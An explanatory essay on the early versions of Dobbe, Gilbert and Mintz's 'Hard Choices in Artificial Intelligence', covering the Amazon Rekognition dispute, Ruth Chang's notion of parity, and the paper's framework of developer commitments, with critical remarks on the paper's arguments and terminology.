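# The Early Versions of "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" (2019 to 2020) and How the Argument Changed by 2021

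## Which early versions exist, and how are they related?

"Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence", by Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, is about what it means for an AI system to be safe and who should decide. It argues that mathematics alone cannot settle this, because the people a system affects disagree about what safety requires, and that developers therefore have to make room for objection and negotiation while they build the system. The paper exists in two rather different full texts. The earlier is Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz's *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a preprint subtitled "Addressing Normative Uncertainty through Sociotechnical Commitments". Normative uncertainty here is uncertainty about which values should guide a system, and the commitments are pledges that developers make to the people affected. The later text is Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert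 and Mintz's *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (2021), an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. A short talk, two conference posters and a manuscript that has never been made public came between the two.

At the end of 2019 Dobbe worked at the AI Now Institute, a New York University centre that studies the social consequences of AI. He came from engineering and had written his doctorate on monitoring and controlling safety-critical systems such as power grids. Gilbert was a doctoral candidate in "Machine Ethics and Epistemology" at the University of California, Berkeley, with a background in philosophy, sociology and political theory. He also belonged to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Mintz had taken his doctorate at Berkeley and held a postdoctoral fellowship in industrial engineering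 at Georgia Tech, where he worked on machine learning for personalised healthcare. Most of these details come from the biographies in AI for Social Good's *Schedule*, the programme of a December 2019 workshop. By the time the journal article came out, Dobbe had moved to Delft University of Technology and Mintz to the University of Wisconsin-Madison. A footnote to the article states that all three contributed equally, and no version records who wrote which part, so its claims belong to all three.

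### The publication record

| Date | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2019 | Preprint on arXiv, a public server for research papers | Full text, with an appendix on philosophical views of vagueness |
| 14 December 2019 | NeurIPS Joint Workshop on AI for Social Good | Five-minute talk, "Hard Choices in AI Safety", and a poster with the label "Best Poster" |
| 7–8 February 2020 | AIES conference, New York | Poster, and a single page (242) in the proceedings |
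| 22 June 2020 | Submission to *Artificial Intelligence* | Manuscript, no public copy known |
| 31 May 2021 | Revision | Revised manuscript |
| 10 June 2021 | Second preprint on arXiv | Near-final text of the article |
| 5 July 2021 | Acceptance | |
| 14 July 2021 | Online publication, volume 300 | Final text |

The argument is probably older than the first date in the table. The workshop was held at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and AI for Social Good's *Call for Papers* set a deadline of 6 September 2019 for submissions of up to four pages, plus about four pages of supplementary material. If the authors met it, they had a short version ready more than two months before they posted the preprint. The organisers placed the talk in a track on responsible AI, for which they had asked philosophers and machine learning researchers for work built around cases. The paper suited the track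 because its running example was a public dispute over Amazon's face recognition software.

It is hard to say how far the short version differed from the preprint, because no separate workshop paper has turned up, although the organisers meant to put camera-ready papers online. The abstract in the workshop programme matches the preprint's word for word, which suggests that the argument was the same in outline. SlidesLive (2019) hosts a recording of the talk under the same abstract. The poster also survives, and is number 92 in the list of accepted papers, where AI for Social Good labelled it "Best Poster".

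The subtitle of that poster, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz's *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has "Resolving" where the preprint's has "Addressing". The authors distinguished three things people may mean by safety: protection from harm, robustness under adverse conditions, and resiliency, an effective response when something goes wrong. Below that they set out a grid that lists the challenges and dilemma of each stage of development, along with a virtue for developers to cultivate. They also listed uses for the framework, including removing obstacles technology workers meet when they object to a project, such as non-disclosure agreements and retaliation.

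In the grid, the preprint divides development into design, training and deployment, while the poster divides it into featurization, optimization and integration. The 2021 version keeps the poster's names, although a sentence lower down on the poster still uses the older three. Posters were due on 17 November, three days before the preprint went online, so the poster may not be a later condensation of the preprint. More likely, the authors already had both sets of names that month, and the preprint preserves the older set.

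The preprint seems most closely related to the conference submission. AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, closed its call on 4 November 2019 and announced its decisions on 4 December. Its *Accepted papers* page lists "Hard Choices" among the posters. CHAI's notice of the acceptance, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, carries the same abstract. The table of contents on the bibliography site researchr gives the paper one page and the neighbouring papers seven each.

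AIES's *Call for Papers* let authors print only a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper, so that they could later publish in a journal that refuses work already in print. Page 242 is almost certainly an abstract of this kind, and the preprint is the obvious candidate for the full paper. The preprint's layout also fits the conference rules, which allowed six pages of text and one of references, followed by appendices of any length. Its long discussion of vagueness comes after the references. This evidence doesn't prove that the preprint and the AIES submission are the same text, but they can hardly differ much.

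All the public appearances up to February 2020 thus go back to one abstract and, as far as anyone can tell, one argument. The versions diverge after that. The journal received a manuscript four and a half months after the conference, and the authors returned a revised one more than eleven months later. Ten days after the revision, and before the journal had accepted the paper, they posted the second preprint, which presumably reproduces the revised manuscript. They posted it as a new entry rather than an update of the old one, so both preprints remain online under nearly the same title. The quickest way to tell them apart is by the subtitle, which only the 2019 text has.

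No public copy of the June 2020 manuscript has been found, so readers cannot tell which changes the authors made before the journal's reviewers saw the paper and which they made in response to the reviewers.

### Two forerunners

Pairs of the three authors had worked together before, though never all three. In the position paper *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Dobbe, Sarah Dean, Gilbert and Nitin Kohli objected that the debate on fair algorithms dwelt on biases already present in the training data. They drew attention to two other sources of bias. Technical bias, which they treated as a problem of knowledge, comes from how engineers formalize part of the world. Emergent bias, which they described as feedback, arises once a system is in use. A familiar example is a crime forecast that sends more patrols to a district, where the officers then record more crime,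 which raises the next forecast. As a remedy, they pointed to value-sensitive design, a family of methods for taking account of human values throughout a technology's design. CHAI's *Thomas Krendl Gilbert Publishes “A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making”* (2018) records the paper's presentation at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

Both kinds of bias also appear in the 2019 preprint. Dobbe and colleagues warn that a model's limits create technical bias, since they can leave people no way to express or protect a value the model does not represent. They also want developers to look for emergent biases during training.

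The other forerunner, *Epistemic Therapy for Bias in Automated Decision Making* (Gilbert and Mintz, 2019), borrowed the notion of an "alief" from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. An alief is a belief-like disposition with a feeling attached. Someone who knows that a glass walkway is safe but is still afraid to step onto it has an alief that conflicts with a belief. Gilbert and Mintz applied this idea to machine learning systems, which produce explicit propositions, some of which offend their designers' moral intuitions. For instance, an image captioning program may label a woman on a snowboard as a man because its training data associate sport with men. Gilbert and Mintz called such an output an "alief-discordant belief". They advised engineers to examine the conflict, and warned against patching the output until it no longer offends or giving up the intuition because the model's output contradicts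 it.

Their example of the second mistake was a 2017 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who trained a neural network to predict sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Gilbert and Mintz thought the researchers had too readily set aside their doubts about reading character from faces, and had not seriously considered that people choose dating photographs to signal their orientation to possible partners. The 2019 preprint also lists the study in its references.

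The structure of Gilbert and Mintz's advice mattered more for what followed. They divided the making of a system into data, model training and engineers, and made demands of each. Data should be documented, and the people they classify should be able to challenge them. Outside specialists should be able to question a model's assumptions. Engineers should learn to notice and handle the conflicts that remain. When one layer fails, responsibility passes to the next, ending with the engineers. The preprint also sets out a sequence of stages with duties at each and takes an interest in the character of the people who do the work, but it gives the public a much larger role. In "Epistemic Therapy", one aim is for engineers to find a conflict before the public does, and the right to contest covers only the data and the model. The November 2019 preprint calls for objections from affected people at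 every stage.

### The terms and the two research communities

A *sociotechnical* system consists of technical parts and of people, organisations and rules, none of which can be understood apart from the others. Whether a face recognition program is safe depends on its error rate, but also on the confidence level at which police accept a match, what officers do next, and whether a wrongly matched person can complain. In the 2021 article, Dobbe and colleagues support this view with systems engineering, where safety is an emergent property, which means that it comes from the interaction of the components and an engineer cannot find it by inspecting any one of them.

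A *reward function* is the formula that scores outcomes and so tells a learning system what to aim for. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the system receives a number *r* after each step and gradually comes to prefer actions that raise the expected value of the total

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Everything that matters has to enter through *r*. Suppose an engineer gives a delivery robot 1 point for each parcel and takes away 50 for knocking into a pedestrian. The engineer has then decided, perhaps without noticing, that fifty parcels make up for one collision (discounting aside). The journal article uses the broader term "objective function" for a mathematical statement of a system's goals.

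*Value alignment* is the project of making an AI system pursue what the people it serves value. The 2021 version defines it more narrowly, as building systems whose specification is sufficient "to learn the structure of human values". The three authors dispute the assumption, visible in this wording, that such a structure already exists for a machine to discover.

In 2019 this project was largely the work of researchers concerned with existential risk, here the danger that very capable AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They worried most about a powerful system with a slightly wrong objective. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others proposed one response, which the preprint discusses. In their model, a robot is rewarded according to a human's reward function, but it does not know that function and has to infer it from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell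 and Gillian Hadfield later compared reward functions to contracts, which never foresee every case, and suggested that robots might fill the gaps using the norms of the society around them. Their paper appeared in the same proceedings as "Epistemic Therapy" (dblp, *AIES 2019*).

The other community worked on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, and its typical cases were systems already in use. One of the best known was COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Researchers answered with mathematical definitions of fairness, and soon found that the definitions conflict. Gilbert and Mintz mention several such impossibility results. A simple one is in a 2017 paper by Alexandra Chouldechova that the preprint cites. Let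 *p* be the share of a group that goes on to reoffend, PPV the share of those rated high-risk who do so, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly rates high-risk is then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV is 60% and FNR is 40% in both groups, but 50% of one group reoffends and 30% of the other, the false alarm rates are 40% and 17%. No adjustment can equalise all three measures while the groups' rates of reoffending differ, unless the program makes no false alarms. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept, and the formula doesn't determine that choice. Other scholars in this community, closer to sociology and law, went further and doubted whether formal definitions were the right way to approach fairness.

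Dobbe and colleagues had ties to both the technical researchers and the critics. Gilbert worked at CHAI, which Russell had founded, while AI Now, Dobbe's institute, had published some of the sharpest criticism of the technology industry, including a 2019 report on gender and race in AI that the preprint cites. In the preprint, they fault technical work on alignment for not looking beyond the reward function. They agree with the critics that any formal specification of values leaves some people out, but they do not want to conclude that designers can do nothing. They hope to combine the intuitions of both sides.

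## Why did the 2019 preprint say that safety is a matter of hard choices?

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. Amazon objected to the test, and the 2019 preprint uses their dispute as its running example. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz thought that better measurements of the software's accuracy would not settle the dispute, because the two sides had different ideas of what a safe system is.

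### The Rekognition dispute

In *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, Snow (2018) described the ACLU's test of Amazon's Rekognition software. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it for the face of every member of the House and Senate, using Rekognition's default match settings. The test cost $12.33. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. People of colour made up 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches. Given Congress's 535 members, the software falsely matched about one in ten members of colour and one in twenty-five of the others.

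Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. Wood (2018) replied for Amazon, in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, that the default of 80% suited general uses and that police should use 99%. The ACLU (2018) answered that Amazon had given the figure as 95% only the day before, and that a 2017 blog post Amazon wrote with an Oregon sheriff's office had used 85%.

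The police in Washington County, Oregon, used the service even more loosely. According to *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, they had no minimum threshold, and the software showed them the five best matches however low the scores. When journalists reported this, an Amazon manager defended it by saying that people reviewed every lead. Amazon later went back to recommending a 99% threshold.

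Dobbe and colleagues wrongly write in the preprint that the ACLU used the arrest photos to "train" Rekognition. Snow and Wood both describe a search of a database. The service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, likewise describe a service that converts faces into "face vectors", which it stores and searches on the customer's behalf. An organisation that trains a model may cause its errors, but the ACLU supplied only the photos and used Amazon's model and threshold. Its choice of photos could still have affected the racial disparity, since a database with many black faces gives a black politician more chances of a false match. The preprint's criticism that the ACLU had not explained how it built the set is therefore still partly justified.

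Dobbe and colleagues' account also makes Amazon's position look more consistent than it was. They report that the ACLU's threshold was lower than recommended, but don't mention that it was Amazon's default. They also say that Amazon had not explicitly intended the system for matching politicians with arrestees. Yet the 2017 blog post had shown readers how to search arrest photos in this way, as the ACLU pointed out in a reply that the preprint cites.

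In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition. Amazon extended it indefinitely in May 2021 (ACLU, 2021), and it was still in the AWS terms in May 2026. The moratorium covers face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing persons. Other clauses require law enforcement agencies to have a trained person examine the evidence before acting on a match, and to disclose publicly that they use the system. Those clauses don't include a confidence threshold.

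Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that the restriction to criminal investigations appears in archived copies of the terms only from 26 June 2020, about two weeks after the announcement. In January 2024 journalists found that the FBI was using Rekognition in an image analysis project. Amazon denied any breach, and the government's description of the project did not mention faces. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee alleges in a lawsuit that Amazon sold the technology to British police, while Amazon maintains that it has kept its promise. The moratorium remains company policy. Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026) reports that members of Congress have revived a bill under which federal agencies would need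 explicit authorisation from Congress for biometric systems.

### Three senses of safety

Dobbe and colleagues examined the dispute using the three senses of safety that also appear on their poster: protection, robustness and resiliency. They argued that each word hides a disagreement.

Amazon and the ACLU meant different things by *protection*. Amazon could say that Rekognition protected people if it worked as the company and its customers had agreed. Under that private contract, a customer who picked the wrong setting had misused the product. The ACLU wanted a public assurance that would also cover people who had never signed anything. On its view, correcting false matches afterwards was unacceptable because everyone who encountered the system would have to live with Amazon's definition of harm. "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" describes two ways to resolve the conflict. Either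 one definition takes absolute priority, or developers mark clearly where each applies and submit to a consistent outside standard. The recorded confidence thresholds of 80, 85, 95 and 99% suggest that Amazon and its customers had no settled definition either.

*Robustness* raises the question of who should adapt. The preprint imagines Amazon apologising to Congress, inviting more tests and promising better accuracy, and argues that this would probably not have satisfied people. Waymo publishes safety reports on its self-driving cars, but residents of Phoenix still complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in a trial. The burden of adapting can fall on public officials, who reform a city's institutions until it is ready for face recognition, or on engineers, who refine the tool until it is ready for the city. The preprint borrows Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple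 zone" for the problem of where responsibility lands. The Oregon case illustrates this problem, since Amazon defended the low scores on the grounds that officers checked them.

*Resiliency*, the response when something goes wrong, requires some idea of what going right means. For a face recognition system, this includes what counts as a face and what one may infer from it. Luke Stark, a critic the preprint cites, held that software which ranks facial features at scale will push any institution towards discrimination, and that regulators should allow it almost nowhere. On his view, such software has no proper way of working that a response could restore. Michal Kosinski, who studied sexual orientation and photographs, thought that it could reveal patterns people miss. Dobbe and colleagues conclude that choosing between these views means choosing what kind of society people want.

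The preprint adds that the ACLU and Amazon never reached this level of abstraction. That seems wrong about the ACLU. Snow wrote that an identification, "whether accurate or not", could take away people's freedom, and warned that face surveillance would discourage protest and religious practice. Both objections would stand even if every match were correct, so the case supports the preprint's thesis better than its authors noticed.

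### Four views of conflicting values

The preprint treats all this as a problem of *vagueness*, the lack of a clear boundary for applying a word. Nobody can say how many grains make a heap, and "safe" seems to have similar borderline cases. An appendix sets out four responses and attaches an example from AI to each. (The authors regrouped them in 2021.)

*Epistemicism* is the view that a complete ranking of values exists but people don't know it. The main example is William MacAskill's proposal of second-order norms for choosing when one is unsure which moral theory is true. In the simplest version, one scores an option under each theory, weights the scores by one's confidence in the theories, and adds them up. Dobbe and colleagues object that this works only if each option is better than, worse than or equal to every other. They also count reward learning as epistemicist. Geoffrey Irving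 and Amanda Askell, for instance, suggested asking people what they want, training a model on the answers and optimising AI systems against the model. Dobbe and colleagues object that such schemes can never formalise everything, that they try to fix both the content and the procedure at the outset, and that they fit poorly with the range of values across cultures.

This classification is rather rough. A system can learn an approximate reward function even if nobody believes in a final ranking of all values. The appendix also puts Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield among the epistemicists, although the body of the preprint praises them for seeing that reward functions need support from social institutions and presents its argument as an extension of theirs.

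*Semantic indeterminacy* is the view that the relation between values is itself ambiguous or arbitrary. Dobbe and colleagues attribute it to software engineers who treat the ambiguity as a business opportunity, and who may then neglect whatever their data leave out. They illustrate it with Mark Zuckerberg's bet that there is a "fundamental mathematical law underlying human social relationships" that governs what people care about. The quotation would fit better under epistemicism, though, because someone who expects to discover such a law thinks there is a fact to be found.

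The appendix defines *value pluralism* as the view that no scheme can order values, because people's reasons for holding them are incomparable. The preprint applies this label to Kate Crawford and Mireille Hildebrandt. Crawford described the places where engineers design algorithms as scenes of everyday conflict, and drew on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy depends on keeping conflict open. Hildebrandt went further, calling for "agonistic" machine learning, built around contest, and for designers to treat the human self as something no computation can capture. The label is unfortunate, because someone can believe in many values and still think that they are comparable. The preprint also describes the philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work it mainly relies on to argue against incomparability, as a value pluralist.

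Dobbe and colleagues call the fourth view *intuitive comparability* and credit it to Chang. Equality and liberty have no common unit, yet people compare them when they have to. Somebody on a diet can choose sensibly between a banana and a donut, although nutrition and taste are different kinds of good. Dobbe and colleagues present this view as a "lens" for looking at AI safety and say they don't claim it is philosophically superior to the others. For their purposes, it sits between the positions of the reward learners and the critics because it allows reasoned choices between values without a formula for making them.

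### What parity means

Chang's own term is *parity*. Two options are on a par when they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. A hard choice is a choice between such options, even when the stakes are small. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, retells the argument of Chang's 2017 paper "Hard Choices" with an example about dessert.

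Suppose Alice has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and cares only about which tastes better. She finds neither better than the other. If they were equally good, a numerical score for taste would give

*t*(pie) = *t*(sorbet).

She also prefers the pie with whipped cream to the plain pie:

*t*(pie with cream) > *t*(pie).

If the pie and the sorbet were equal, the pie with cream would have to be better than the sorbet. But Alice may well be as undecided as before, in which case the pie and the sorbet were never equal. This is the *small-improvement argument*. It is meant to show that "better", "worse" and "equal" are not the only possibilities. Ignorance cannot explain Alice's indecision, because she knows how everything tastes.

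Choices about safety can follow the same pattern. A city council may be torn between banning police face recognition and allowing it at a 99% threshold with human review. Adding a yearly audit would improve the second option, but members could still find it no better than a ban. If their judgement is sound, no single safety score can rank all three policies.

The argument so far does not rule out that the options are incomparable. Chang replies that people facing hard choices often conclude, rationally, that they have most reason to take one option. Her 2002 paper "The Possibility of Parity" adds an argument about artists. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. A series of tiny improvements could make the sculptor as good as Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one tiny step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo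 must be comparable too. Critics have noticed that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which a series of harmless steps leads to a false conclusion.

Chang says that when options are on a par, the reasons the world supplies don't settle the choice. A person can then create a new reason by committing to one of the options, which Chang calls "standing for it". Someone who commits to a career in this way gains a new reason to pursue it.

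### Is parity a kind of vagueness?

The phrase "intuitive comparability" doesn't appear in any of the passages that the preprint quotes from Chang. Goodman, who discusses the same 2017 paper at length, writes only of "parity" and options being "on a par." The authors probably coined the phrase themselves. It is less exact than "parity," because an intuitive comparison may show that one option is plainly better, which makes the choice easy.

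A more serious problem is that the preprint presents parity as one of four approaches to vagueness. In Goodman's retelling, Chang rejects ignorance, incommensurability (the lack of a common measure) and incomparability as explanations of hard choices, which is not quite the list that the preprint attributes to her. Her 2002 paper, which the preprint cites, argues directly that hard cases of this kind are not cases of vagueness. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, people can settle the matter by stipulation or even by tossing a coin, and no important question remains. But someone who tosses a coin between two careers still faces the question of which one to choose.

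Other philosophers, such as John Broome, think that vagueness does explain the hard cases. If it is indeterminate whether the pie is better than the sorbet, adding a little cream may well leave it indeterminate. Whichever side is right, the difference matters for AI because a regulator can resolve vagueness by drawing a line, as the law does by setting adulthood at eighteen. If "safe" were only vague, a rule that police must use a 99% threshold might be enough. Under parity, drawing the line is itself the hard choice, and somebody has to take responsibility for it. The preprint's conclusion therefore depends on parity, and its discussion of vagueness somewhat weakens the case.

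### From one person to many

Chang's account concerns one agent with one set of reasons, but the users of Rekognition, its makers and the people it might misidentify are not one agent. A sheriff may think that face recognition is clearly worth having, while a civil rights lawyer thinks that a ban is clearly better. Neither faces a hard choice in Chang's sense, and disagreement between people is not evidence that the options are on a par.

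Even if everyone did find the options on a par, it would still be unclear how one party's commitment could bind the others. If Amazon puts its will behind a 99% threshold, it gains a reason to defend that threshold, but this gives a man whom the police stop after a false match no reason to accept it. Dobbe and colleagues spend little time on this step in 2019, when they equate Chang's will-based reasons with the new criteria that clashing communities must specify.

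The 2021 article replies that such choices become political when they involve several stakeholders. The preprint had already called choices made for a diverse group "fundamentally political" and given developers a duty to mediate between the parties. The reply is reasonable, but it changes what supports the argument. Chang explains how a person can be justified in choosing when reasons don't settle the choice. A political decision needs a different justification, such as a fair procedure in which the losers had a say and can reopen the matter. The preprint takes this part of its argument from Elizabeth Anderson's work on democracy, which stresses what institutions learn from dissent, and applies it to the design, training and deployment of a system.

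The case for dissent would therefore hold even if Chang were wrong about parity, because people who disagree about safety need a fair way to decide either way. Parity adds a reason to doubt that more research will remove that need, since even well-informed people of goodwill might find that there is no best answer.

### Can a machine make a hard choice?

Goodman cites the preprint as a different attempt to apply Chang's work to AI, and concludes more bluntly that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. Machine learning requires an objective function that gives each outcome one number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Options on a par are not equal, and neither is better than the other, so no such function can represent them.

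He directs this against attempts to infer people's values from their behaviour. Alice might choose the pie over the sorbet on Monday, and the sorbet over the pie with cream on Tuesday. A learner that takes each choice as a sign of at least equal value gets

*u*(pie) ≥ *u*(sorbet) ≥ *u*(pie with cream) > *u*(pie),

which is impossible. In practice, as Goodman notes, these methods assume that people choose with some random error, so the learner would put Alice's behaviour down to noise and give the desserts nearly equal scores. Its predictions might be quite good. It would still have mistaken a hard choice for indifference, and would expect a large enough series of small improvements to tip the balance at a definite point.

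Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Several mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and he argues that some of them are on a par, so people must commit to one before anyone can build it into a system. Conflict between two definitions forces a trade-off, but it does not establish parity, because one of them may be clearly better in a particular setting. Lasting disagreement about fairness does not establish parity either, for the same reason as in the case of the sheriff and the lawyer. His claim that AI *should not* decide is easier to defend, because it rests on the value of people taking responsibility for what they stand for. He says little about which people should do so, the question Dobbe and colleagues spend most of their effort on.

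The claim that AI *cannot* decide depends on the system using a single number, and designers have alternatives. Kangyu Wang's 2025 paper "Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?" examines systems with several objectives. One common method adds the objectives up with weights, which brings back the single number. Another, Pareto optimisation, keeps them separate and ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on one. This method treats all trade-offs alike, even easy ones where a tiny loss on one objective brings an enormous gain on another. Wang thought that an ensemble, a group of models working together, was the most promising way for a system to recognise a hard choice. He knew of no technique that would let a system resolve a hard choice by deliberation, since it could not change its own goals. A system that recognised hard choices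 could at least pass them to people, who would then have to decide whose commitment counts.

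## What did the 2019 preprint ask developers to do?

Dobbe and colleagues proposed a set of commitments for developers, meant to bring other people's objections into the work while it can still change. If no formula can settle a hard choice about safety, people have to make it, and those people are often developers. Dobbe and colleagues did not think developers could avoid this by staying neutral, since refusing to take sides helps keep things as they are. But they also did not want developers to choose alone.

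### The framework

The preprint sets developers three kinds of challenge and a virtue to cultivate at each of three stages: design, training and deployment. The *formal* challenge is a trade-off that developers cannot avoid. The *substantive* challenge is to make a commitment that leaves room for other people's values. The *discursive* challenge is to talk with the people involved about what the problem is and whether the system would solve it.

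| Stage | Formal challenge (dilemma) | Substantive challenge | Discursive challenge | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Model-based or model-free | Choose a model that leaves people free to form their own values later | Check the design with stakeholders and expect to revise it | Context discernment |
| Training | Verification or validation | Commit to a form of validation that present stakeholders accept | Agree within the team on how to verify the system in use | Team consensus |
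| Deployment | Exit or voice | Keep a channel open for users to express their values | Give users public reasons to trust the channel | Public accountability |

The case for listening to objections comes from Elizabeth Anderson's 2006 article "The Epistemology of Democracy", which is about how democracies learn. One model she found inadequate is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. On this model, the losers should conclude that they were probably mistaken, and further protest has little use.

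Anderson preferred John Dewey's view of democracy as a kind of experiment. People with different experiences pool what they know, vote for a policy and see how it turns out. If it fails, they find out through protests and later elections. Her example was community forestry in South Asia, where groups that kept women out of decisions lost what the women knew about the forest.

Dobbe and colleagues treat the design of an AI system in the same way. A man stopped by the police after a false match knows things that an accuracy test cannot measure, such as whether the officers mentioned the software and how long it took him to clear his name. The preprint therefore calls for channels for dissent before, during and after the developers commit to particular values.

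### Design: what should the system be able to model?

In reinforcement learning, a *model-based* system plans using a representation of how its surroundings respond to its actions, while a *model-free* system learns directly which actions tend to bring reward. A model-based delivery robot in a hospital might plan its route on a map, on which staff could mark a ward as closed. A model-free robot might learn from many trips that turning left at the lift tends to bring reward, but it would have no map for staff to correct.

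Dobbe and colleagues use "model-based" and "model-free" more loosely. The model-based question is what knowledge of the field developers should build in, and the model-free question is which signals the system may use for its predictions. For Rekognition, they see a choice between hard-coding limits on its use and letting the algorithm extract whatever signals make it most accurate. They suggest two ways Amazon could have responded to the ACLU. It could have automated more of the decision, giving up some human oversight for better accuracy on the photos of Congress. Or it could have proposed a governance structure to decide where the tool may be used and which facial features it may represent.

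The terms "model-based" and "model-free" fit this example badly, because a limit on use is compatible with either kind of learning. Amazon could refuse to show police any match below 99% without changing how the software represents a face. In 2021, Dobbe and colleagues renamed the dilemma and kept that contrast only as an illustration. The important point in both versions is that somebody has to decide what the system will be unable to represent.

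The virtue at this stage, *context discernment*, is the skill of seeing which features and actions to rule out before deployment. The preprint takes the idea from the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Sean Dorrance Kelly, who described a craftsman as someone who discerns meanings that are already there. A team with this skill might decide that its software should never guess sexual orientation from a face, even if its guesses were accurate.

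If the parties still disagree, "the option of not designing the system should remain viable". Without this provision, objectors could at most change the details of a system that would be built anyway. The preprint applies the provision only to the design stage and has no similar one for withdrawing a system already in use, as Amazon did with its moratorium on police use. The 2021 versions keep the provision and also adopt a definition of the AI life cycle that allows a system to be retired at any point in its operation.

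### Training: verification or validation?

Training sets the numbers inside the model. The dilemma is how a team should divide its limited time between two kinds of checking. The preprint mixes up the names of the two kinds.

NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, gives the standard meanings of verification and validation. Verification shows that "the product was done right", meaning that it meets every written requirement. Validation shows that "the right product was done", meaning that it does what customers and users need where they will use it. SEBoK's *System Verification*, from an online guide to systems engineering, likewise connects validation with working on the right problem. If Rekognition's specification required it to report every match above the customer's threshold, the software could pass verification and still be unfit for police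 work.

The preprint swaps the usual definitions of verification and validation. It defines verification as "Was the right system built?" and validation as "Was the system built right?" The more detailed questions under each heading are only partly reversed. Those under verification include whether the system meets users' needs, which NASA counts as validation, but also whether it can predict what it was meant to predict. Those under validation cover emergent biases, manipulation and "hidden utility monsters", which mostly do belong under validation in the ordinary sense. (In Robert Nozick's thought experiment, a utility monster gets so much pleasure from every resource that maximising total happiness would mean giving it everything.)

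In discussing Rekognition, the preprint uses "verification" and "validation" in the standard way. It describes how Amazon set its confidence levels through internal verification and how the ACLU's test revealed a weakness in validation. Swapping the two words throughout would therefore not correct the text.

Dobbe and colleagues corrected half of the mistake in the 2021 preprint. They now begin verification with "Does the system meet its specifications" and validation with how the system performs in its empirical context. Both are right, but the old glosses follow in brackets, still reversed, and the question about users' needs is still under verification. They left all this unchanged in the journal article. The slip doesn't damage the main argument, but it could cause misunderstandings in practice. If a team told a regulator that it had "verified" a system, the regulator would understand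 that the system met its specification, while the team might mean that it had built the right thing.

It is also doubtful that verification and validation form a dilemma. In NASA's process, a product needs both, and it goes on to validation after it has passed verification. The two compete only for time and money. That can still matter, because a team that puts all its resources into accuracy in well-understood conditions may end up with a system that fails people who are rare in its data. NASA recognizes that a product can pass verification and fail validation, and warns that the developers may then have to negotiate with stakeholders, redesign the product or even cancel it. But NASA's engineers validate against a settled record of what stakeholders expect, and Amazon and the ACLU would have written different records for Rekognition. The preprint is more useful than NASA's handbook in drawing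 attention to such disagreements.

Amazon let customers set the confidence threshold with a slider and advised them on settings for different uses. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that this was enough to establish consensus among everyone concerned, and give members of Congress, government agencies and Amazon's employees as examples. Their examples leave out the people in the arrest photos, who would be the ones wrongly identified when police search such a database.

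*Team consensus*, the virtue for this stage, is harder to reconcile with the rest of the framework. The preprint says it comes from "forcing agreement among system engineers" about how to divide their resources. But a dissenting engineer may be right, for example in insisting on more tests with dark-skinned faces. Stakeholders also have to find the validation commitment acceptable, yet the discussion at this stage takes place within the team. In 2021 the authors replaced team consensus with "stewardship", which asks engineers to let stakeholders' concerns guide how they use their limited resources.

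### Deployment: exit or voice?

The last dilemma goes back to Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a company, organisation or state can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain. Hirschman thought economists paid too little attention to voice. If every manufacturer sells dangerous cars, a buyer gains little by switching, but buyers can campaign together for safer ones. He also saw that exit can weaken voice. When dissatisfied parents move their children to private schools, the public schools lose some of their most active critics, which officials may welcome. The 2019 preprint takes exit and voice from Flew's *The Citizen's Voice* (2009), an article on what Hirschman's ideas contribute to debates about media and citizenship.

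On exit, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to ask whether users can withdraw completely, whether there is an alternative, and what happens to their data afterwards. On voice, they want developers to ask whether users can make proposals and whether anyone considers and tests those proposals. A system treats people as consumers in a market if it relies on exit and as citizens if it relies on voice.

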